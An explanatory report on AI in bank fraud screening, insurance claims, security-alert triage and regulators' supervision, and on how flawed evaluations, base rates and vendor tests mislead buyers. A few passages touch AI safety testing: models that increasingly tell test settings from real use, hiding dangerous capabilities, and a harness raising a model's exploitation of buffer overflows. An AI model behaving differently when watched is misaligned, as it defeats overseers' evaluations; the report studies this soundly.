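# AI in corporate risk, consumer protection and cyber defence decisions, and what happens when its evaluation is flawed

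## The decisions and the tests behind them

Banks, insurers, retailers, security teams and consumer authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort loan applications, card payments, insurance claims, security alerts and other cases that arrive faster than staff can read them. Staff check only some of the outputs by hand, since checking them all would mean redoing the work the systems took over. The organisations rely instead on tests of the systems, often run by the company that built or sells them. An error in a test can then affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices it.

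One such decision is whether to block a payment. On 1 October 2025 the security systems of Kroo Bank, a British bank, flagged a standing order from a customer, Mr H, to another account in his own name. The payment was genuine. The bank restricted his whole account from 3.20am until 5.07pm, other payments due that day also failed, and he had to make eleven payments by hand. Kroo gave him £40 as a goodwill gesture. The ombudsman sided with the bank in *DRN-6048841*, a ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. He reasoned that no fraud system is entirely reliable and that each bank has to choose its own level of risk, weighing the annoyance that wrong flags cause customers against the refunds it may owe for missed frauds. He described the system as automated but did not say whether it used AI.

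Insurers sort claims in a similar way. When a German pet owner with an Allianz policy uploads an invoice, software extracts the text and AI models compare fields such as the invoice date and policy number with the policy data. Uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically. The company's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes its system for spoiled food in Australia, a common small claim after storms. Seven AI programs handle steps from coverage checks to fraud detection, and a person makes the final payout decision. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. That caution is sensible because a customer whose claim is wrongly refused has to fight for the money, while a wrongly paid claim usually costs the insurer a few hundred dollars at most.

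In cyber defence, the comparable step is closing an alert. Microsoft's Defender security product includes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. When an alert arrives, the agent examines the evidence and classifies the activity as malicious or harmless. Microsoft says the agent resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. Mr H complained because he knew the bank's system had erred, but when an alert is wrongly closed, the attacker may be the only person who knows of the attack. The mistake can then stay hidden until the damage shows.

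### Three sectors

Corporate risk covers the decisions a company makes about its own exposure to loss: whom to lend to, which transfers look like money laundering, which payments are fraudulent, which suppliers may fail, which transactions auditors should examine, and which risks to insure and at what price.

In consumer protection, companies make decisions about individual customers, such as whether to refuse a refund or stop a shopper at the door, while public authorities decide which companies to investigate on customers' behalf. The Polish and Salvadoran consumer authorities drafted the *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence* for UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. The checklist describes AI that looks for misleading marketing and manipulative website designs, ranks complaints and helps to target enforcement, and it warns of biased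 algorithms and excessive reliance on their outputs. A mistake in this work may lead an authority to investigate an honest trader or give low priority to a complaint about a real fraud.

Cyber defence includes detecting intrusions, triaging alerts or findings (deciding which to handle first), finding flaws in software, and deciding which flaws to patch first.

The sectors overlap. Kroo's block on Mr H's account was a fraud-risk decision, but it was also a consumer matter. A test that counted only the fraud losses Kroo avoided would have left out the effect on Mr H.

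### What counts as a test

An evaluation is any structured test meant to show what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. A capability evaluation tests what the system can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A safety evaluation tests whether it avoids harmful behaviour, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Validation is the user's own check that a system works for the purpose and population it will serve. It guards against what banks and US supervisory guidance call model risk, the potential for loss or harm from decisions based on a model's output.

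*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks measure abstract qualities such as mathematical ability, for which no definite metric exists, so the designer has to define the quality and then find tasks that represent it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. One part of construct validity is content validity, the degree to which the tasks cover everything important about the quality. Another is criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as the correlation between the score and some outside measure of the same quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it claims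 to measure.

Two more things affect a model's score without any change in the skill being tested. One is contamination, which means the model's training data included test questions or answers. This inflates the score, as a leaked exam paper would. The other is the harness, the set of tools, permissions, checks and instructions around the model. A model that can run code and retry its failures may do far better than the same model answering once from memory.

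Many of the decisions above come down to a yes/no test, and such a test has four outcomes.

| Outcome | Payment | Security alert |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Bank blocks a fraud | Agent leaves a real attack open for an analyst |
| False positive, or false alert | Bank blocks a genuine payment | Agent sends harmless activity to an analyst |
| False negative, or miss | Fraud goes through | Agent closes a real attack as harmless |
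| True negative | Genuine payment goes through | Agent closes harmless activity |

Microsoft's labels can confuse newcomers. The agent marks an alert "False Positive" when it classifies the alarm as mistaken, but if the attack was real, that classification is a false negative.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which security analysts sorted queues of 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Each queue held five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. The AI agent's verdicts, some of which Bono had deliberately falsified, flagged four of the five malicious emails and one of the 20 harmless ones. Sensitivity (also called recall), the share of bad cases a system catches, was 4/5, or 80%. Specificity, the share of good cases it correctly leaves alone, was 19/20, or 95%. The base rate, the share of all cases that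 are bad, was 5/25, or 20%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, was 4/5, also 80%. Precision and sensitivity match here only by coincidence. Where attacks are rarer, precision falls even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### From test to decision

Five things link a test to a decision: what the testers measure, how they score it, how they or the vendor report the score, who relies on the report, and what those people do. A vendor often controls the first three and the customer only the last two, so it is hard for the customer to spot mistakes in the first three.

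Testing AI with professional exams is an example of measuring the wrong thing. Passing the bar exam shows that a language model can answer exam questions, but not that it can do a lawyer's daily work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) takes this example from the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor and applies it to business software. Such exams do not test whether a model can use several tools in sequence or make decisions under uncertainty, which make up much of the work a company would hand over.

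Microsoft's phishing trial had a better task, since the emails came from real reports, but its scoring is weak. Expert graders judged 11 of the 93 emails malicious, and the agent classified every one correctly. In Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples, precision and recall were about 80%. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would catch all of a random eleven about one time in twelve (0.8^11 ≈ 0.086), so the perfect score doesn't show whether the agent misses no attacks or one in five. Bono recognised this problem and planted the false verdicts partly to imitate the lower accuracy.

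The headline figure nevertheless comes from the perfect score. According to the abstract, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that is the figure a purchasing committee will see. The factor drops to 5.0 at 80% precision and recall, and to 3.1 if malicious emails also make up 20% of the queue instead of about 12%. The paper reports all three figures, and all are large gains.

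Someone then relies on the test result for a purpose the test did not cover. Microsoft has extended its phishing agent to alerts about stolen identities and cloud servers. It introduces the wider product by citing the phishing agent's improvements in "controlled evaluations", though it does label the new functions a preview. A security manager can learn little from the agent's record on emails about how well it recognises a cryptocurrency miner on a cloud server. Validating the agent on cloud alerts from the manager's own company would show this.

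Even a sound and honestly reported test may not show how people will use the output. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, against 17% for analysts working without the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny automation bias. Still, the analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict caught 54% of those threats, and they would have caught none if nobody had reviewed the emails. Bono therefore goes too far in concluding that little is lost by leaving "harmless" verdicts unreviewed, as the product does, because analysts mostly agree with them anyway. Reviewing takes time, since nearly all the emails marked harmless really are. Whether it is worth that time depends on how many attacks the agent lets through,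 which could not be determined from the eleven emails.

Banks face the same choice when a system flags a transaction. A card issuer can text the customer to confirm an unusual purchase, as Visa describes. Kroo froze the account. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5385511*, a TSB customer complained that after an automated system flagged his £700 transfer to a friend, the bank blocked his online payments and referred the matter to the police. After a false alert, a customer may spend a few seconds answering a text or be visited by a police officer, depending on how the bank responds. The accuracy of the fraud system doesn't affect which of these happens.

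### Testing one's own tool, and testing the attacker's

Defenders and regulators also depend on tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because criminals and hostile states may use these models. If a new model can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours, a monthly patching schedule is too slow. A regulator may also want to know whether a model can do this before deciding what safeguards its developer needs.

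A company that deploys an AI tool is at risk when the tool's test score is too high, whereas a defender who wants to know what attackers can do with AI is at risk when the score is too low. Scores that are too low are easy to produce by accident.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In such a flaw, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. When a later project put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model is old now, but the lesson still applies. A model may fail a test only because the testers used it badly, so evaluations set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

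How much this matters depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for human misuse, testers need to consider only what people can get out of the model. Testers with good tools and access to versions without safety training can probably get more out of the model than an amateur could, but they might not get more than a state's hackers. A company testing its own fraud tool has an easier task because it chooses the harness the tool will run in and can test the tool in that harness.

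Other weaknesses make false reassurance more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Public benchmarks also leave some subjects untested. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% dealt with the tendency to make things up and 31.2% with reliable performance. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and government institutes also run private tests, so this finding applies only to the tests that outsiders can check.

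### Predictive models and language models

"AI" in these sectors covers two different kinds of software. The first, a classical predictive model, takes set kinds of data and returns a number or a category. From the bank's point of view, Visa's fraud scoring for card purchases works this way. According to PaymentsJournal, the system gives each payment a score from 1 to 99 based on details such as the amount, the time of day and whether the customer has used that shop before, and the bank that issued the card then decides whether to approve the payment. A bank can test the score by running it over last year's payments, for many of which it now knows the truth, and counting the four outcomes: fraud caught, fraud missed, genuine payments flagged and genuine payments passed. This test is nearly the same task as the job itself, but the method has gaps. For example, a lender never learns whether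 the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A general-purpose language model reads and writes text and can attempt almost any task described in words. Microsoft says its phishing agent uses a large language model, rather than static rules, to judge the intent of an email. The agent's verdicts depend on both the model and its harness. Analysts can correct the agent in plain language and store the correction as a lesson that influences later verdicts, so the agent a company runs may differ from the one it tested months earlier. Contamination is also a greater worry with these models, because they learn from vast collections of text that may include the test. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Because abilities are this uneven, success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

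For these reasons, we can learn little about one kind from evidence about the other. A long record of accurate credit scores doesn't justify letting a language model write credit assessments, nor is a fraud score unreliable because a language model invents facts. Many products combine several kinds. Allianz's pet claims pass through text recognition and then through models that check the fields, and each step can fail in its own way. The insurer could not tell from an overall accuracy figure which step to repair.

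## Surveys of where AI is already used

The systems at Kroo, Allianz and Microsoft may not be typical. Regulators, universities and consultancies have surveyed firms to find out how common such systems are. The most detailed answers come from finance, where regulators run the surveys themselves.

### British financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports on a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. It was the fourth in a series. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded, and that 86% of them used AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Some of that growth may come from a change in who answered, since the 2024 survey had 118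 respondents, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The regulators have also changed the scope of their questions since 2024, and they caution against comparing the years directly.

A firm counts as using AI whether its software drafts emails or refuses loans, so the kind of AI it uses is more informative than whether it uses any. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of reported uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two categories are not identical, but that difference is very unlikely to explain the whole increase. The shift towards generative AI makes testing harder, because a bank has no ready-made list of right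 answers for a language model's summary of a loan application.

Only the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The regulators asked how much the agents may do alone:

- 80% of firms had agents that support decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within rules fixed in advance.
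- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

A firm with several agents can appear at several levels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The 2% that made the headlines amounts to about two firms. Some of the other 98% probably also let AI make some decisions without a person, since an agent that acts within preset rules, as in the 46%, need not wait for anyone to approve each action. A person has approved the rules, but that is a weaker check if the agent misjudges which rule applies.

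No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report. The questions about agents also leave out older software. A bank can decline a payment because of a predictive model's card-fraud score, without any agent being involved, so the 9% doesn't show how many customers already receive automated decisions.

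Customers are more likely to meet an agent in conversation. Among the full respondents, 16% used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them or planned to. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a loss isn't covered, the customer may never submit the claim, and the firm would then have no decision to review. Firms may nevertheless regard these conversations as less sensitive than approving a claim.

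Other surveys give much higher figures for autonomy. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. In 41% of their organisations, agents could make or approve material business decisions, including initiating financial transactions (21%) and signing and executing contracts (19%). CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey.

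The populations differ, but the meaning of "autonomy" probably explains more of the gap. EY's respondents could reasonably say that an agent that approves supplier invoices below £500 approves business decisions, while a British bank would probably class the same agent as acting within preset rules. EY's 41% is therefore better compared with the British 46%, which is close to it. Quoting only the 2% or only the 93% would be misleading.

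### Reliance on suppliers

Outside suppliers provide a growing share of these systems. In the British survey, third-party implementations made up 17% of AI uses in 2022, a third in 2024 and 39% of AI systems in 2026. The share was higher among systems that firms classed as highly material, at 53% in 2026, up from 35% in 2024.

The 53% is a share of systems, and a few firms reported many of them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. The figure therefore depends heavily on how those ten companies obtain their systems, and a small lender may buy all or almost none of its systems from outside.

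The press, including 凤凰网, also reported that only 24% of firms understand their third-party systems deeply and that 81% mainly rely on suppliers' assurances. The legal summaries are more precise. According to Lewis Silkin, 24% of firms *relied on* deep technical understanding for third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) applies the 81% to highly material third-party systems, for which firms relied on "vendor assurance and contractual arrangements". Neither summary includes the word "mainly". The two percentages add up to 105%, so if they share a base, some firms must have relied on both their own understanding and the supplier's assurance.

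Even in the narrower wording, this is the closest thing in the surveys to direct evidence that companies base decisions on other companies' tests. For the systems that matter most, four firms in five rely at least partly on what the supplier tells them. If the supplier has tested its model badly, the bank may approve the model based on those flawed tests.

The percentage doesn't distinguish between kinds of "vendor assurance", though, which could mean a full test report, an outside certificate or a sales department's answers to a questionnaire. It also includes contracts, which can make the supplier pay for an error but don't help the bank find it. Nor do they help an applicant who never learns that the model misread her income.

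The 24% figure for "deep technical understanding" is also less damning than it looks, because a bank can validate a fraud model on its past payments without understanding how the model works internally. The more important figure is how many firms run such a check on their own cases, which the 24% doesn't measure.

Firms themselves have argued for this kind of testing. The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants argued that the traditional approach to validation, which emphasises how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of the whole system and on limiting what it may do. The argument has merit, but it also suits firms that find validation slow and expensive.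 Participants also complained that cautious risk departments may delay deployment.

Their proposal depends on monitoring, but only about half of the full respondents reported ongoing monitoring. Tests for leakage and periodic review were each reported by about half as well. Human approval and checks on vendors before deployment were more common. Most firms also had governance in place, with 94% reporting firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards and 84% reporting a central forum for governance or model risk.

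This is risky with a supplier's model because the supplier can change it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts who advise the Bank and the FCA said that firms may have little control over updates, which suppliers often make at short notice, and that they have limited visibility over model design and changes in performance. A bank might test a model in March and be running a different version by May, and if it doesn't monitor the results, its only evidence will be the March test.

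Many firms also share suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships reported in that category, and the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% in theirs. These figures count relationships, regardless of how much work each provider does. Because firms share suppliers, one faulty test could affect many banks at once. If the developer's evaluation of a popular model misses a weakness in reading payslips, for example, every lender using the model for that purpose may make similar mistakes. Switching providers would take time. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan.

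Banks, suppliers and regulators also disagree about who should answer for such a mistake. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed all three groups. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution (38%), but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A bank that accepts a supplier's test may therefore think it has shared the responsibility, while its regulator still holds it fully responsible.

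### Finance worldwide, insurance and cyber defence

The Cambridge survey, published in April 2026, is broader than the British one but less detailed about individual decisions. It covers 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached what the researchers call advanced adoption.

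Those averages are weighted towards young technology companies. Fintechs made up 58% of the financial firms in the sample, and 47% of them had reached advanced adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. A larger share of traditional institutions would have lowered the overall figure.

The Cambridge survey found that 57% of firms were using AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk, including firms that were only running pilots. A pilot may run beside the old system without affecting any customer, so these figures are upper limits on the share of surveyed firms where AI influences actual decisions. Of the firms surveyed, 52% reported adopting AI agents, but more than half of these were only running pilots (29% of all firms, against 23% that had gone further).

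Most firms don't train a large model themselves; 63% used internal workflows built on external foundation models, and 76% used models from OpenAI, the most common supplier. The reliance on a few developers is therefore not limited to Britain. The survey also found that 55% of firms, and 76% of large institutions, had difficulty measuring the value of AI. Value is not the same as accuracy, but a firm that doesn't track what a system achieves will struggle to notice when it performs worse than expected from the supplier's test.

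Both surveys covered insurers. Tech Monitor reports that 95% of the insurers in the 2024 British survey used AI, which it singles out as especially high. This is weak evidence of how insurers make decisions, because an insurer with either of Allianz's two systems would count as a user of AI, whether software or a person settles the claim.

The highest figure for cyber defence comes from Hong Kong, where the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's markets regulator, surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 90% were using frontier models for cyber defence or assessing them for it. The firms said the models helped them analyse information faster and detect more. If the percentage refers to the 20 groups, it represents 18 of them. Some of those may only have been considering the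 models, and the figure does not show how extensively the others used them.

The same survey found that 30% of the institutions used AI agents in business operations and another 25% were piloting them. The agents retrieved information, drafted text, developed software and carried out some trading-related activities. Ninety percent of the institutions had connected AI tools to internal systems. A connected tool is more useful to a security team because it can look up accounts and logs directly, but it can also do more damage when it is wrong, particularly if it has permission to make changes.

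British financial firms are also turning to AI for cyber defence, partly because they fear what attackers will do with it. 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Lewis Silkin reports that managers are concentrating on finding and patching vulnerabilities, and that many firms expect to use AI in security operations, vulnerability identification and incident response.

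None of these percentages separates the steps of a security team's work. Reading a log, closing an alert and disconnecting a server are all cyber defence, but mistakes in them do very different amounts of harm. An unnecessary disconnection interrupts business at once, so a person will soon notice it, unlike a wrongly closed alert. A company might sensibly require approval for disconnections and still be unprepared for wrongly closed alerts, which are more dangerous.

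In the EY survey, 65% of organisations could immediately halt an agent or withdraw its access, and 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action, 77% of those with this coverage had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The 62% may be too high, because organisations can report only the errors they notice, and these organisations had incomplete monitoring. EY, which advises companies on such controls, notes that its findings show correlation and not causation.

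### The authorities' own systems

Public authorities use AI less than the firms they supervise. Of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48% were still exploring AI or not engaging with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% had begun to scale it up. The most common supervisory use was market surveillance and misconduct detection, where 31% were piloting or using AI, followed by supervision of firms' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing (27%) and consumer protection (25%). The consumer protection figure doesn't distinguish systems that rank complaints from those that search advertisements for false claims.

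Authorities buy AI from the same suppliers as other organisations. Among authorities, 65% built internal workflows on external foundation models, and 48% used models from OpenAI. A bank could use a model to answer complaints while an authority used the same model to look for complaints that banks had mishandled. If the model made errors on a certain kind of complaint, the bank might mishandle those complaints and the authority might not notice.

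National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that Britain's FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator". One agent, which the FCA calls its market first responder, will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. It will use data sets of a billion rows a day to help the FCA act faster against market abuse. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to review documents that firms send in, and to introduce tools for overseeing 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

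The FCA wants these tools to free its supervisors for more complex work. Simpler cases would then presumably get less human attention, so it would matter how well the agent judges which cases are simple. The Mills Review, an earlier report on AI in retail finance that recommended such a supervisory model, says the FCA will have to calibrate its tolerances so that more monitoring doesn't discourage innovation, competition or reasonable risk-taking. That is a warning about false positives, whereas the public case for investment has concentrated on misses. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, justified spending on the authority's own AI by citing the roughly £15 billion that financial crime costs Britain each year. That figure doesn't include what honest firms spend answering unnecessary inquiries.

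The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition and consumer law, has a tool that scans public tenders for signs of bid-rigging, where supposed competitors secretly agree who will win. Its plan for 2026–27 includes AI agents that detect harm to consumers on a large scale. The CMA also has an "Internet Lab" that simulates a customer's path through a website and captures evidence for enforcement. It has stressed that advanced technology complements its legal and economic analysis and doesn't replace it.

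Lawyers and economists will examine the tool's suspicions before the CMA acts, which protects companies the tool has flagged but not the customers of companies it has overlooked. Staff who start from the tool's list have no particular reason to examine an overlooked company, and the CMA would have to investigate some unflagged companies to learn how many cases it was missing.

### Which decisions, and how much autonomy

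The table lists the survey figures alongside the individual systems from the previous section. The autonomy column shows where a survey gives the share of firms using AI for a task but not what the AI may do on its own.

| Decision or task | Sector | Degree of autonomy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a card payment | Corporate risk and consumer protection | AI scores the payment and the issuing bank decides | Visa |
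| Detect fraud | Corporate risk | Not stated; 57% of financial firms at pilot stage or beyond | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Model a borrower's credit risk | Corporate risk | Not stated; 54% of financial firms at pilot stage or beyond | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Execute a trade, initiate a payment or approve a customer outcome | Corporate risk and consumer protection | At most 9% of British firms use agents for any one of these or plan to within a year | DIGIT |
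| Make or approve a material business decision | Corporate risk, all industries | 41% of organisations let agents do this | EY |
| Settle a German pet insurance claim | Consumer protection | Fully automatic for 49.7% of claims; staff handle uncertain cases | Allianz |
| Pay an Australian claim for spoiled food | Consumer protection | AI prepares the case and a person decides | Allianz |
| Communicate with customers | Consumer protection | 16% of British firms use agents for automated communications | DIGIT |
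| Close a security alert | Cyber defence | Agent closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest to analysts | Microsoft |
| Analyse threats with a frontier model | Cyber defence | Not stated; 90% of large Hong Kong institutions use or are assessing this | HK01 |
| Supervise small wholesale-market firms | Public authority | Planned agent for about 9,000 firms; supervisors concentrate on complex work | National Law Review |
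| Look for bid-rigging in public tenders | Public authority | Tool flags suspicious patterns and staff analyse them | National Law Review |

### Why the percentages disagree

Estimates of how many British financial firms use AI run from about a fifth to nearly all. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The regulators had published their figure of 75% a few months earlier. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports a 2026 survey by Finastra, which sells software to banks, in which 99% of firms used AI.

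These results need not contradict each other. The official survey grouped finance with real estate, and its wider results showed that large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. A survey with many small brokers and letting agents will therefore produce a lower figure than one with many large banks. The lower figure is more useful for counting companies that need advice on AI, while the higher one is more useful for judging the risk of wrongly blocked payments, because large banks have most of the customers.

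Firms also choose whether to answer. A bank with an AI department has someone who can complete a long questionnaire about AI, while a firm without one may not bother. The British results on agents may be even less typical, because only 105 of the 196 respondents gave full responses. Legal 500 rightly repeats the caution that the results describe only the firms that took part.

Respondents also have reasons to slant their answers. A bank describing its AI to its supervisor benefits from appearing careful, which could lower the figure for broad autonomy and raise the figure for written policies. An executive answering a consultancy's survey about new technology may prefer to appear advanced. Both incentives would widen the gap between the British 2% and EY's 41%, though nobody has measured by how much.

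Some survey figures are defined too broadly to be very informative. EY found that 99% of organisations had experienced a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. The definition included incorrect actions that a safeguard had blocked. The survey did not measure severity, so an agent that tried to open a file without permission would count the same as one that paid the wrong supplier. The figure mainly shows that agents make mistakes.

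Even an accurate count of a firm's AI systems is a poor guide to the decisions they make. If a bank has a hundred writing assistants and one fraud model, fraud makes up about 1% of its AI systems, but the fraud model may decide more about customers in an hour than the assistants do in a year. The FCA's AI Spotlight Observatory, an online collection of uses from more than 200 organisations across 150 areas of activity, has the same limitation. It helps firms find ideas, but it doesn't show how many customers each use affects, and firms apply to appear in it.

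Allianz's 49.7% is more useful than most of the survey percentages because it is a percentage of claims. A regulator could ask every firm for similar figures: how many payments, claims or alerts each system handled last month, how many of those a person reviewed, and how often that person changed the result.

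## How a test error becomes a decision error

A difference of two percentage points between a test and real use can mean 20,000 more false alerts over a million payments, and the bank and its customers have to deal with each one. The difference looks small because vendors report errors as percentages.

### Precision and the base rate

The precision of a system's alerts depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, here called b. Of all cases, the system correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × b. It also wrongly flags some of the good cases, which make up 1 − b of the total, and these false alerts come to (1 − specificity) × (1 − b). Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

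precision = (sensitivity × b) / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

If bad cases are rare, even a small error rate among the many good cases can produce more false alerts than there are bad cases to find. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare bad cases are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

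Axelsson then did the same calculation for an imaginary office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share drops only slightly, to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be. He also thought that security staff would stop taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. No experiments on security staff existed at the time, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships.

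The formula holds only if the sensitivity, specificity and base rate all describe the cases the system will meet in use, and all use the same unit of measurement. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if the vendor measured it per event, and ten if per record.

### A payment example

In this invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A fraud-detection system had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity in the vendor's test. When the bank uses it, sensitivity is still 99% but specificity is 97%, perhaps because the bank's customers travel more than the people whose payments were in the vendor's test. Each false alert costs the bank $50, and each fraud the system stops saves $950.

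| | Vendor's test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99% | 97% |
| Frauds stopped | 990 | 990 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Savings from stopped frauds | $940,500 | $940,500 |
| Cost of false alerts | $499,500 | $1,498,500 |
| Result | $441,000 gain | $558,000 loss |

The bank can work out beforehand how precise the alerts need to be. At a precision of p, the average alert saves 950p dollars and costs 50(1 − p) dollars. The two are equal when p = 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%. The system's precision is above 5% in the vendor's figures, so the bank buys it. In use, its precision is below 5%, and the bank loses money.

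Even a fall in specificity to about 98.1% would erase the gain. Sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity had dropped by two points and specificity had stayed at 99%, the bank would have missed 20 more frauds and earned $19,000 less than expected. The two-point drop in specificity costs $999,000 because it applies to 999,000 genuine payments.

A buyer should therefore ask how many genuine payments the vendor tested, and whose they were. If the true specificity is 97% and the vendor tested only 100 genuine payments, the test had about a one in five chance of producing at most one false alert, which would let the vendor honestly report a specificity of 99% or better. Overall accuracy doesn't help the buyer either, because a system that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of the payments in this example correctly, compared with about 99.0% for the vendor's system in its own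 test.

Another bank's experience can also mislead. At a bank with twice as much fraud, the same system with 97% specificity would have a precision of 6.2% and earn $384,000, so that bank could sincerely recommend it.

The threshold calculation assumes that the costs are the same for every alert, which is rarely quite true. The £40 that Kroo paid Mr H makes $50 plausible for a blocked account, but many false alerts cost a bank much less, and the cost of each may rise when staff have more alerts than they can handle. Average precision can also hide differences between alerts. If the system gives each payment a score, as Visa's does, the bank may be able to ignore the lowest-scoring alerts and keep those with a precision above 5%. Even if the average is the vendor's 9%, some low-scoring alerts might lose the bank money.

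### Zero failures in a short test

A perfect test result can mislead buyers too. Suppose an AI agent handles 300 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^300, which is 5% when f is about 1%. If the rate were above 1%, the testers would very probably have seen at least one failure. More generally, if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to doctors who read or report complication rates of zero. The rule works well when n is above 30.

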